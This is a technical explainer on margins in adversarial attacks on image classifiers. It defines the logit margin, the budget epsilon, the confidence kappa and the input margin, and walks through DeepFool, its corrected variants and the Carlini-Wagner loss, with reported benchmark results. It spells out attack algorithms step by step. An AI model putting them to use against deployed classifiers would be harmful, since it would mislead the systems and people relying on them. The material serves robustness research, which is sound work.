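# Margins in Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks and Margin-Free Attacks in Latent Space

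## Three things called a margin in adversarial attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied the effect most closely in images, where the altered picture looks like the original to a person, but a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the copy. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made a classifier with 1,000 classes mislabel photographs by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

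Most methods for making such images, known as attacks, change pixels directly and use the classifier's gradient to decide which ones to change. A smaller family works in the latent space of a generative model, the space of internal codes from which the model produces images. Papers on both families use the word "margin" for different things.

### Classifiers, logits and the decision boundary

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of *h* by *w* pixels gives *hw* numbers between 0 and 1, and a colour picture gives three times as many. From this list a neural network computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into probabilities:

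$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Suppose a network gives "cat" a logit of 5, "dog" 3 and "truck" 1. The probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) relies on this fact in a proof.

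The most useful of these differences is the logit margin, the lead of one class over its strongest rival. For an image $x$ with correct class $c$ it is

$$m(x) = z_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} z_j(x).$$

In the example, the logit margin of "cat" is 2, so "cat" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "dog". A negative margin means the classifier has misclassified the image. At a margin of zero, two classes tie, and *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) defines the decision boundary as the set of points where this happens.

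### Attack goals, access and distance

A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because it has to produce a label the attacker chose beforehand, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. How much harder depends on the label, so Carlini and Wagner reported each targeted test for a random target, the easiest wrong class, and the hardest wrong class.

They also assumed white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the loss (a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse) with respect to the input pixels. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which the attacker keeps fixed. The attacker's gradient has one number per pixel value, giving the direction in which a small change to that value would raise the loss and how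 fast the loss would rise.

An adversarial example also has to stay close to the original, so attackers need a measure of distance. Three are common. If $\delta$ is the perturbation (the altered image minus the original), then:

- the L0 norm counts the pixels that changed;
- the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes;
- the L-infinity norm is the largest single change.

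For a greyscale image of four pixels, the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) has an L0 norm of 2, an L2 norm of 0.05 and an L-infinity norm of 0.04. The perturbation (0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03) has norms of 4, 0.06 and 0.03. The second is larger by L0 and L2 but smaller by L-infinity, so which perturbation is smaller depends on the norm.

The difference between the norms grows with the size of the image. CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class test set, has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. Shifting every number by 8/255 gives an L-infinity norm of only 0.03 but an L2 norm of 1.74. Changing one colour value in one pixel from 0 to 1 gives 1 on all three norms. The faint change to the whole image is therefore larger by L2 but smaller by L-infinity. Carlini and Wagner conceded that no such metric matches human perception perfectly, and used all three because earlier work had.

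### Budget, confidence and distance to the boundary

**The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε)**, is a limit on the input. Whoever runs the attack fixes it in advance, in a chosen norm, and counts no image outside it. The fast gradient sign method shows it at its simplest. In the notation of *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), with $g$ for the gradient of the loss, the attacker computes

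$$x^{\text{adv}} = \Pi_{[0,1]}\big(x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g)\big),$$

where $\Pi_{[0,1]}$ clips every value back into the valid range. Each pixel value moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so that the L-infinity norm of the change cannot exceed ε. Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, call this limit the "noise margin" or "attack margin".

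**The confidence margin, kappa (κ)**, is the lead in logits that the attacker requires for the wrong class before counting the attack as complete. With κ = 0 a tie is enough, while with κ = 5 the wrong class must be at least $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as any other. Carlini and Wagner built this parameter into the loss function of their attack. Kappa has the same unit as the logit margin, but kappa is a threshold the attacker chooses, whereas the logit margin can be measured at any image.

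**The input margin** is the distance from a clean image to the model's nearest decision boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) defines it equivalently as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision. The image, the network and the norm determine this margin, so nobody sets it. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, call it simply the "margin", as does *Does simple trump complex?*.

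The input margin determines whether any attack can succeed within a given budget. No attack with ε = 0.01 can succeed on an image that lies 0.02 from the boundary. An image 0.005 from the boundary has an adversarial example within that budget, though a weak attack may miss it.

### How the logit margin bounds the input margin

The logit margin takes one run of the network to compute, but the input margin of a deep network is, in general, intractable to compute exactly. It is therefore useful to relate the two, and Lipschitz constants make this possible. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance its input moves.

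Let $L$ be such a constant for the logit margin. A correctly classified image starts with a logit margin of $m(x)$, and on the boundary the logit margin is zero. On the way there it has to fall by $m(x)$, and it cannot fall faster than $L$ per unit of distance. The input margin $d(x)$ therefore satisfies

$$d(x) \geq \frac{m(x)}{L}.$$

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, proves a version of the bound that uses a Lipschitz constant $K$ for the whole vector of logits, measured in the same *p*-norm as the input. No perturbation smaller than $m(x) / (2^{1-1/p} K)$ can then change the label. The factor $2^{1-1/p}$ arises because two logits can move towards each other at once. Under L-infinity, each can shift by up to $K$ per unit of distance, so the gap between them can shrink by up to $2K$. Under L2 the factor is √2, so with a logit margin of 2 and $K = 10$,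 no perturbation smaller than about 0.14 can change the label. Ngnawé and colleagues write the bound without this factor, which is correct if the constant is for the logit margin itself.

The same reasoning connects all three margins. To go from a lead of $m(x)$ for the right class to a lead of κ for a wrong one, the logit margin must fall by $m(x) + \kappa$, so the image must move at least $(m(x) + \kappa)/L$. In the example, κ = 5 would need a change of at least 0.49. Equivalently, a budget of ε limits any wrong class's lead to at most $L\varepsilon - m(x)$. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) bases a detector on this limit. An adversarial example made within a limited budget must land near the boundary, where its small logit margin can reveal it.

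However, the bound guarantees only a minimum distance, because $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere and the slope near most images is lower. Suppose $L = 10$. One image has a logit margin of 4 and lies 0.5 from the boundary, while another has a logit margin of 2 and lies 1.0 away. Both satisfy the inequality, yet the image with the larger logit margin is easier to attack.

Even in a linear classifier, the gap in logits and the distance to the boundary can rank rival classes differently. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which introduced an attack that approximates a network by linear pieces, shows that the exact distance to each rival class in a linear classifier is the gap in logits divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. If the second-place class is 2 logits behind and the divisor is 4, its boundary is 0.5 away. If the third-place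 class is 3 logits behind and the divisor is 10, its boundary is nearer, at 0.3.

Logit margins also depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit of a network by ten leaves its labels, decision boundary and input margins unchanged but makes its logit margins ten times larger. A given κ is therefore much easier to reach on the rescaled network, so κ values do not carry over from one model to another without some care.

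Ngnawé and colleagues tested how closely input margins and logit margins agree in 32 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. Nearly all the classifiers had been trained to resist attacks. The researchers estimated the input margins of 10,000 test images by running an attack that searches for the closest boundary point, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by logit margin. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the models, and was 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two. The two margins put more than nine in ten pairs of images in the same order at a correlation of 0.85, and fewer than two in three at 0.28.

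So the logit margin is often a good guide to which images are vulnerable, but a model's general robustness does not predict whether the margin will be a good guide for that model. The model with a correlation of 0.43 was among the most robust on CIFAR-10. The result also has little bearing on ordinary networks, where nearly every image lies close to a boundary and there is little reason to rank images by vulnerability.

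Turning the inequality into a useful guarantee is harder still. Luo notes that multiplying together the norms of the network's layers gives a global Lipschitz constant with little computation, but the resulting bound is typically loose, and that exact local constants are feasible only for small networks. In practice, researchers use Lipschitz arguments to find a lower bound on the input margin and successful attacks to find an upper bound.

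### Two optimisation problems

An attacker wants a confident error from a small change to the input, but a more confident error usually requires a larger change. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, describes the search as a problem with two objectives. Attacks optimise one objective and constrain the other.

| | Minimum-norm attack | Fixed-budget attack |
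|---|---|---|
| Goal | minimise $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ | maximise the loss at $x+\delta$ |
| Condition | the label at $x+\delta$ is wrong | $\lVert\delta\rVert_p \leq \varepsilon$ |
| Valid image | $x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$ | $x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$ |
| Result for each image | a distance | success or failure at ε |
| Name in Zhang and colleagues | zero-confidence attack | fix-perturbation attack |

The table gives the untargeted forms. In a targeted attack, the minimum-norm condition becomes "the label is *t*", and the fixed-budget attacker minimises the loss for class *t*.

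The input margin is the size of the optimal solution to the untargeted minimum-norm problem. Attacks don't always find the shortest perturbation that works, so they can overestimate this margin. The examples they return tend to lie almost exactly on the decision boundary, which is why Zhang and colleagues use the term "zero confidence". An attacker can instead require a wrong class to lead by at least κ, rather than accept any wrong label. Zhang and colleagues add a tiny offset of this kind to make sure that the image lands on the wrong side of the boundary. They write the offset as ε, which most of the field uses for the perturbation budget.

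Zhang and colleagues consider the fixed-budget problem easier than the minimum-norm problem. Its constraint is a convex ball around the original image, and an attacker can clip an image that falls outside the ball back into it. In the minimum-norm problem, the constraint depends on the classifier's decision and is neither convex nor differentiable. DeepFool therefore approximates the classifier as linear, while Carlini and Wagner move the constraint into the loss.

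The attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which an attack achieves its aim, also means different things for fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. For a fixed-budget attack, it measures success at a single ε. A minimum-norm attack could in principle succeed on every image by perturbing it as much as necessary, so its success rate means little without the distances. From those distances, an evaluator can count how many fall below any ε and plot accuracy against budget.

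Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that robustness tests should report this curve because the curves of two models can cross. When they changed ε from a standard leaderboard's value, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences they ranked moved at least five places under L2. A claim that one classifier is more robust than another may therefore hold only at the budget tested.

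### What "margin-free" leaves open

Shukla and Banerjee present their latent-space attack as "removing the need for margin-based priors". The prior is the ball of radius ε around the clean image. They train a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second judges them. They set no maximum distance ε in pixels, which is what "margin-free" means in this literature.

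A margin-free attack in latent space can still use kappa, requiring the wrong class to win by a given lead, or it can accept any win. Shukla and Banerjee's loss has no such threshold, but they say that an earlier latent-space attack, Latent Poison, needs a bound on the class decision. The choice of attack doesn't affect the input margin, which is a property of the image and the classifier.

Working in latent space does not by itself make an attack margin-free either. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a method that searches among latent codes but adds a penalty whenever a pixel of the decoded image differs from the original by more than ε. This pixel budget is soft, since the search can exceed it and incur the penalty, but it is still set in advance. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) defines a related term, "unrestricted", as covering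 attacks that change attributes such as colour, rotation or style instead of adding small norm-bounded noise. This term also describes changes to the input and does not specify the required lead in logits.

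## DeepFool: linear steps to the boundary and a small overshoot

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, is a minimum-norm attack. For a classifier that is linear in the pixels, the smallest perturbation that changes the decision can be computed exactly. Deep networks are not linear, so DeepFool repeatedly solves a linear approximation, each time from a new point. It has no confidence margin, and its main setting is the overshoot η, the small fraction by which it lengthens the perturbation so that the image crosses the boundary.

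### Two classes and a flat boundary

Suppose a classifier decides between two classes by the sign of one number, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. The boundary is the flat surface where $f(x) = 0$. Adding a perturbation $r$ changes the output by $w^\top r$, so to reach the boundary $r$ must satisfy $w^\top r = -f(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w^\top r|$ is at most $\lVert w\rVert_2 \lVert r\rVert_2$. Any perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has a length of at least $|f(x)| / \lVert w\rVert_2$, and only one parallel to $w$ is that short:

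$$r_* = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\, w.$$

This is the orthogonal projection of the image onto the boundary. For example, with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -4$, the output for a two-pixel image (0.6, 0.8) is 1. The length of $w$ is 5, so the boundary is 1/5 = 0.2 away. The perturbation (−0.12, −0.16) moves the image to (0.48, 0.64), where the output is zero. The Lipschitz bound $m(x)/L$ is also 0.2, because a linear function is equally steep everywhere.

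For a network, DeepFool replaces $f$ by its tangent at the current image, projects the image onto the surface where the tangent is zero, and repeats from the new image until the sign of $f$ changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this is Newton's method for finding roots. It also amounts to gradient descent with a step size set by the formula.

### Many classes

With more classes, the current label has a separate boundary with each rival. Let $c$ be the label of the clean image. At each image $x_i$ along the way, DeepFool runs through these steps:

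1. For every other class $k$, compute the logit gap $g_k = z_k(x_i) - z_c(x_i)$ and its gradient $w_k = \nabla z_k(x_i) - \nabla z_c(x_i)$.
2. Compute $|g_k| / \lVert w_k\rVert_2$, which would be the distance to that class's boundary if the network were linear.
3. Take the class $l$ with the smallest distance and add $\dfrac{|g_l|}{\lVert w_l\rVert_2^2}\, w_l$ to the image.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go back to step 1.

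The perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

Suppose class A is 4 logits behind the current label and the gradient of its gap has length 4. Class B is only 2 logits behind, but its gradient has length 1. B is the runner-up, but its boundary is 2/1 = 2 away, while A's is 4/4 = 1 away, so DeepFool moves the image by 1 towards A. In a linear classifier, this step would reach the boundary. In a network, the gap to A might still be 0.5 after the step, with a gradient of length 2, so DeepFool would take a second step of 0.5/2 = 0.25. It recomputes all the distances before each step, so the second step could instead go towards B.

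The same method works for other norms. Under L-infinity, the divisor in step 2 becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, $\lVert w_k\rVert_1$, and the step becomes

$$\frac{|g_l|}{\lVert w_l\rVert_1}\, \text{sign}(w_l).$$

Every pixel value changes by the same amount, as in the fast gradient sign method, but the logit gap sets that amount instead of a preset ε.

### Crossing the boundary

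Each step is calculated to make two classes tie, so in a linear classifier the image ends exactly on the boundary. On a curved function, the steps can also approach the boundary from one side without ever crossing it. For example, if $f(x) = x^2 - 0.25$, the boundary is at 0.5. From a one-pixel image with value 1, the tangent steps lead to 0.625, 0.5125 and 0.50015, and in exact arithmetic they never pass 0.5.

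Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by $1 + \eta$, with η = 0.02. In the example, the total change of −0.49985 becomes −0.50985, and the pixel ends at 0.49015, on the other side of the boundary. Since η sets the overshoot as a fraction of the perturbation's length, it doesn't, unlike κ, require any particular lead in logits.

Their pseudocode omits the multiplication, and implementations place it differently. *deepfool.py*, a third-party copy of the attack's Python code on GitHub, multiplies inside the loop. After each step, the program adds 1.02 times the accumulated perturbation to the clean image and checks the label of the result. It also adds 0.0001 to the length of every step, which keeps the steps from vanishing near the boundary. On the one-pixel example, this version would stop after three steps, at about 0.4998.

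CleverHans, a software library of attacks, tests the label without the overshoot. After the loop ends, it multiplies the perturbation by 1 + η once and then clips the image to the valid range. Its images have normally crossed the boundary before the multiplication, while in *deepfool.py* the multiplication may take them across. Two programs with the same η can therefore return perturbations of slightly different lengths. The value of η has hardly changed, and *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) still uses 0.02.

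By default, *deepfool.py* considers only the ten classes with the highest logits, because computing a gradient for each of 1,000 classes at every step is slow. This can miss the nearest boundary, since the class behind it may not be among those ten.

### The original experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the $\ell_2$ norm of each perturbation by that of its image, $\lVert r\rVert_2 / \lVert x\rVert_2$, and averaged this ratio over the test images. They attacked two networks for MNIST (handwritten digits), two for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

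The table shows the DeepFool paper's comparison of its attack with two earlier ones, giving the average relative perturbation and the time per image. For the fast gradient sign method, ε is the smallest value that made the network misclassify 90% of the images. L-BFGS, named after its optimiser, solves a series of optimisation problems that penalise large perturbations. The ImageNet times are from a graphics card and the others from a laptop.

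| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20, 110 ms | 1.0, 20 ms | 0.25, over 4 s |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11, 50 ms | 0.39, 10 ms | 0.12, over 2 s |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023, 1,100 ms | 0.12, 180 ms | 0.024, over 50 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030, 220 ms | 0.13, 50 ms | 0.039, over 7 s |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027, 510 ms | 0.035, 50 ms | not reported |
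| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019, 800 ms | 0.047, 80 ms | not reported |

DeepFool's perturbations were about 4 to 25 times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method, but took 4 to 10 times as long to compute. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, because the fast gradient sign method applied one ε to every image, including those that needed much less, and it changes all pixels equally, which makes the L2 norm large. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the test under L-infinity on the four smaller networks, DeepFool's perturbations were only about two to three times smaller.

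L-BFGS is the harder baseline to beat, since it also searches for small perturbations. DeepFool's perturbations were 4% to 23% smaller than those from L-BFGS, and it found them in less than a thirtieth of the time, usually in fewer than three steps.

The researchers then trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs (passes through the training data) on adversarial examples. With DeepFool examples, robustness rose by about 50% on MNIST and 40% for Network in Network. The test error of Network in Network was 11.2% after training on DeepFool examples, 11.5% after extra training on clean images, and 21.2% after training on examples from the fast gradient sign method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the fast gradient sign method's perturbations were too large, so they trained on DeepFool perturbations doubled and tripled in size, and robustness fell. On MNIST, large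 enough perturbations can turn a "1" into something that looks like a "7", so the network trains on a wrong label.

They measured all these gains in robustness with DeepFool itself, so the results depend on how close it comes to the true minimum.

### Why the result may not be the minimum

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy and say that it may not converge to the smallest perturbation. At each step, DeepFool uses a linear approximation at the current image to pick the class whose boundary seems nearest, but another class's boundary may curve closer. Each step is the shortest only from the current image, so if successive steps point in different directions, their sum is not the shortest route from the clean image. DeepFool also stops at the first misclassified image it reaches, which may lie well past the boundary. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal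 Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, stress that this stopping rule ensures only that the perturbation causes a misclassification.

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) clarified how large the error is by checking two properties that the shortest perturbation must have. It must end on the boundary and meet it at a right angle.

For the first property, they shortened DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images step by step. The share of misclassified images fell sharply only once the perturbations were down to about 90% of their length. If a perturbation ends on the boundary, any shortening should undo the misclassification, and DeepFool's 2% overshoot is too small to explain the difference.

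For the second, they computed the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which should be 1. It averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, but 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, two much deeper ones, so DeepFool's perturbations on the deep networks were far from the ideal direction. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also proved that, in the two-class case, DeepFool converges to the boundary if the image starts close enough to it and the gradient is never too small and changes slowly enough, but the proof doesn't cover the angle.

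### Corrected variants

SuperDeepFool adds a correction for the angle. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, at an image $\tilde{x}$, and computes there the gradient $w$ of the gap between the new class and the original one. It then keeps only the part of the total perturbation that lies along $w$:

$$x \leftarrow x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0)^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\, w.$$

If the perturbation so far is (0.3, 0.4) and $w$ points along the second pixel, the correction changes the perturbation to (0, 0.4) and reduces its length from 0.5 to 0.4. The shortened perturbation may no longer change the label. If it doesn't, DeepFool resumes from the new image and the cycle repeats.

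The next table gives the median L2 norm of the perturbations, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) |
| ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks (ImageNet) | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) |
| Robust network (MNIST) | 5.31 (43) | 1.37 (52) |

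On both ordinary networks, DeepFool's median distance was about three times SuperDeepFool's, so DeepFool made these networks look far more robust than they were. On the robust MNIST network, DeepFool also failed on 6.6% of the images, while SuperDeepFool succeeded on all of them. The original paper's suggestion that DeepFool comes close to the minimum holds much better for LeNet than for deeper networks.

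Brau and colleagues instead wanted an estimate whose error they could bound. For each rival class, their method follows a straight line from the clean image in the direction of the gradient and uses a root-finding algorithm to locate where the line meets the boundary. The estimate is the distance to the nearest of these points. Because the path is straight, they could prove a bound on the error, but only for images already close to the boundary.

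Other researchers have adapted DeepFool to measure distances. To avoid landing too far past the boundary, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, take only a quarter of each step, clip the image to the range of the data, and stop when the distance settles or the gap between the two classes no longer shrinks. To predict which networks would do well on new images, they searched only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. For ordinary input margins, they found that the one-step linear estimate predicted better than repeated DeepFool steps. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) applies the modified algorithm to distances inside a network, where the largest layers have 512,000 dimensions and slower optimisers need too much computation.

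Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool's distance as an upper bound on the input margin and tracked it during training. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again. The average distance peaked after the first epoch and then declined for both training and test images, and they concluded that ordinary training moves the boundary closer to the images. This conclusion depends on DeepFool's error staying roughly constant as the network changes, which calls for some caution given the differences Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found between architectures.

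### Choosing the target

Standard DeepFool is untargeted because the nearest boundary determines the new label. In the example with classes A and B, the first step moves towards A, whichever label the attacker wants. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) states that DeepFool cannot be used for targeted attacks.

A small change to the standard algorithm lets the attacker choose the target class. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) describes a version that always steps towards the boundary with that class. An attacker who wanted B would then start with a step of 2 instead of 1. The loop also has to continue until the model predicts the target class, since a third class may have the highest score after some steps.

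*Tailoring adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for targeted class manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) presents Enhanced Targeted DeepFool, which continues until the network assigns the target class at least a required probability. The attack can continue after the target takes the lead because the step formula uses the absolute value of the gap, so further steps keep pushing in the same direction. In a linear classifier, each of these steps would double the lead. Each step needs the gap for only one class, so the computation per step no longer grows with the number of classes.

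On ImageNet with random targets, the attack without a minimum target probability succeeded on 99% of images, after 23 steps on average, but the target's probability averaged only 0.35. With a minimum of 0.90, the attack succeeded on 98% of images, the target's probability averaged 0.94, and the perturbation was about 40% larger. Some networks were much harder to fool. With a minimum of 0.95, the attack succeeded on 97% of images against ResNet-50 but 89% against a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches), where the average perturbation was five times as large.

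Carlini and Wagner introduced κ, an adjustable required lead in logits, years before Labib and colleagues presented what they believe is the first attack with an adjustable confidence level. Labib and colleagues' probability threshold is closely related to κ. If the target has a probability of at least 0.95, all other classes share at most 0.05, so the target is at least 19 times as probable as any of them. Its lead is therefore at least ln 19, or about 2.9 logits.

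## The Carlini-Wagner attack: confidence written into the loss

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so its user can't choose how decisively the classifier errs. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, introduced a year later, lets the user set this through a confidence margin, κ. Like DeepFool, it is a minimum-norm attack, but it is targeted and minimises a loss function with a general-purpose optimiser instead of taking linear steps.

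### The loss

The attacker wants the smallest change that gives an image the target label $t$. Since this condition is not differentiable, Carlini and Wagner replace it with a continuous function $f$, which is zero or negative when the classifier assigns the target label. They add it to the squared distance with a weight $c$:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x') \quad \text{with } x' \in [0,1]^n,$$

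$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term inside the outer maximum is the largest non-target logit minus the target logit. In the earlier example, with logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", a target of "truck" makes $f$ equal to 5 − 1 = 4. If the search changes the logits to 2, 1 and 3, the first term becomes −1. With κ = 0, $f$ is then at its minimum of 0, but with κ = 5, it is −1 and can still fall to −5.

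While the target's lead, $z_t - z_j$, is below κ, the gradient of $f$ is $\nabla z_j - \nabla z_t$, where $j$ is the other class with the largest logit. A step against this gradient increases the lead. Once the lead reaches κ, $f$ stays at −κ and its gradient is zero. The algorithm then minimises only the distance, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out for κ = 0. The image moves back towards the original until the lead drops below κ and $f$ takes effect again, so the search settles near a lead of κ.

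The zero gradient is a drawback when the attack should keep improving after it succeeds. *DASH* describes a method that learns how much weight to give each of several attacks at each stage of making an image. The method initially gave the Carlini-Wagner attack, with κ = 0, a large weight, but that weight fell during training, largely because of the zero gradient. A larger κ postpones the flat region. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) tested κ at 0.01, 1 and infinity. With an infinite κ, $f$ never becomes flat, and the balance between $c$ and the distance term determines the final lead.

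For an untargeted attack, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, give the form

$$f(x') = \max\Big(z_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x'),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $y$ is the correct class. The first term is the logit margin of the altered image, so the attacker pushes that margin down to −κ. Carlini and Wagner did not use this form in their own tests. They ran the targeted attack against the wrong classes and kept the closest result, which they consider slower but often more accurate.

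### Keeping the pixels valid

Every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. The attacker could clip the image after each step, but this disrupts optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because the next step starts from an image they did not produce. Clipping inside the objective function avoids this problem, but a value that has gone far above 1 has a zero gradient and can get stuck there.

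Carlini and Wagner instead express each pixel value through a new variable $v_i$:

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(v_i) + 1\big).$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every $v_i$ gives a valid pixel value, and the optimiser can change $v_i$ without limit. For example, $v_i = 0$ gives 0.5, 1 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.998. The slope of $x'_i$ with respect to $v_i$ is $2x'_i(1 - x'_i)$, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99, so the same change in $v_i$ alters nearly black or white pixels less. A fully black or white pixel would need an infinite $v_i$. Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, avoids this by shrinking the range of the starting image by about one part in a million.

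Carlini and Wagner tried optimising the loss with plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam was much faster. They ran Adam for 10,000 steps, although in 92% of cases it came within 5% of the optimum in the first 1,000. To reduce the risk of a poor local minimum, they also started the search from several random points around the original image, no farther from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

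### Searching for *c*

A linear classifier with two classes shows why the weight $c$ matters. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 logits and the gradient $w$ of this gap has length 2.5. Moving the image a distance $s$ straight towards the boundary reduces the gap to $5 - 2.5s$, so the boundary is at a distance of 2. With κ = 0, the attacker minimises

$$s^2 + c \cdot \max(5 - 2.5s,\; 0).$$

Before the boundary, the slope of this function is $2s - 2.5c$, which is zero at $s = 1.25c$. If $c$ is 1, the search stops at $s = 1.25$ and the label doesn't change. The attack needs a $c$ of at least 1.6 to reach the boundary. Any larger $c$ also gives a distance of exactly 2, because only the distance term is left beyond the boundary.

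Carlini's program tries nine values of $c$. It starts at 0.001 and multiplies by 10 until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that succeeded. In the example, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 fail and 10 succeeds. The program then tries 5.5, 3.25 and 2.125, which succeed, and 1.5625, which fails. It returns the successful image closest to the original from all the runs. An image counts as successful only if the target class still has the highest logit after the program subtracts κ from that logit.

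In a network, an unnecessarily large $c$ may lead the search to a more distant point, because the first steps follow whatever direction reduces $f$ fastest and ignore distance. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but found worse examples. In 70% of cases, the smallest $c$ that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best for any $c$, and in 98% the distance was within 30% of the best.

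The best value of $c$ also varies widely between images. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found values from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000, and networks trained to resist attacks often needed higher values. The search over $c$ is therefore hard to skip, but it is slow. With nine values of $c$ and up to 10,000 steps for each, the attack took over 35 hours on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they allowed only 100 steps and one fixed $c$, the attack still succeeded on every photograph, but the average distance roughly doubled, from 0.47 to 0.99. Published comparisons often use such a reduced version. *DASH*, for instance, fixes $c$ at 10 and allows 100 steps, which probably makes the Carlini-Wagner attack look weaker than it is.

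### Seven candidate losses

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit gap after testing seven versions of $f$ on 1,000 MNIST cases. The table gives the success rate of each version with the tanh variables, and the average L2 distance over its successful attacks. Softplus, $\log(1 + e^u)$, is a smooth version of $\max(u, 0)$.

| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$: cross-entropy for the target | 2.46, 100% | 4.35, 100% | 7.76, 100% |
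| $f_2$: probability gap, cut off at zero | 4.55, 80% | 3.22, 44% | 2.93, 18% |
| $f_3$: softplus of the probability gap | 4.54, 77% | 3.47, 44% | 3.09, 17% |
| $f_4$: target's probability short of 0.5 | 5.01, 86% | 4.03, 55% | 3.55, 24% |
| $f_5$: logarithm of the target's probability | 1.97, 100% | 3.58, 100% | 6.42, 100% |
| $f_6$: logit gap, cut off at zero | 1.94, 100% | 3.47, 100% | 6.03, 100% |
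| $f_7$: softplus of the logit gap | 1.96, 100% | 3.53, 100% | 6.20, 100% |

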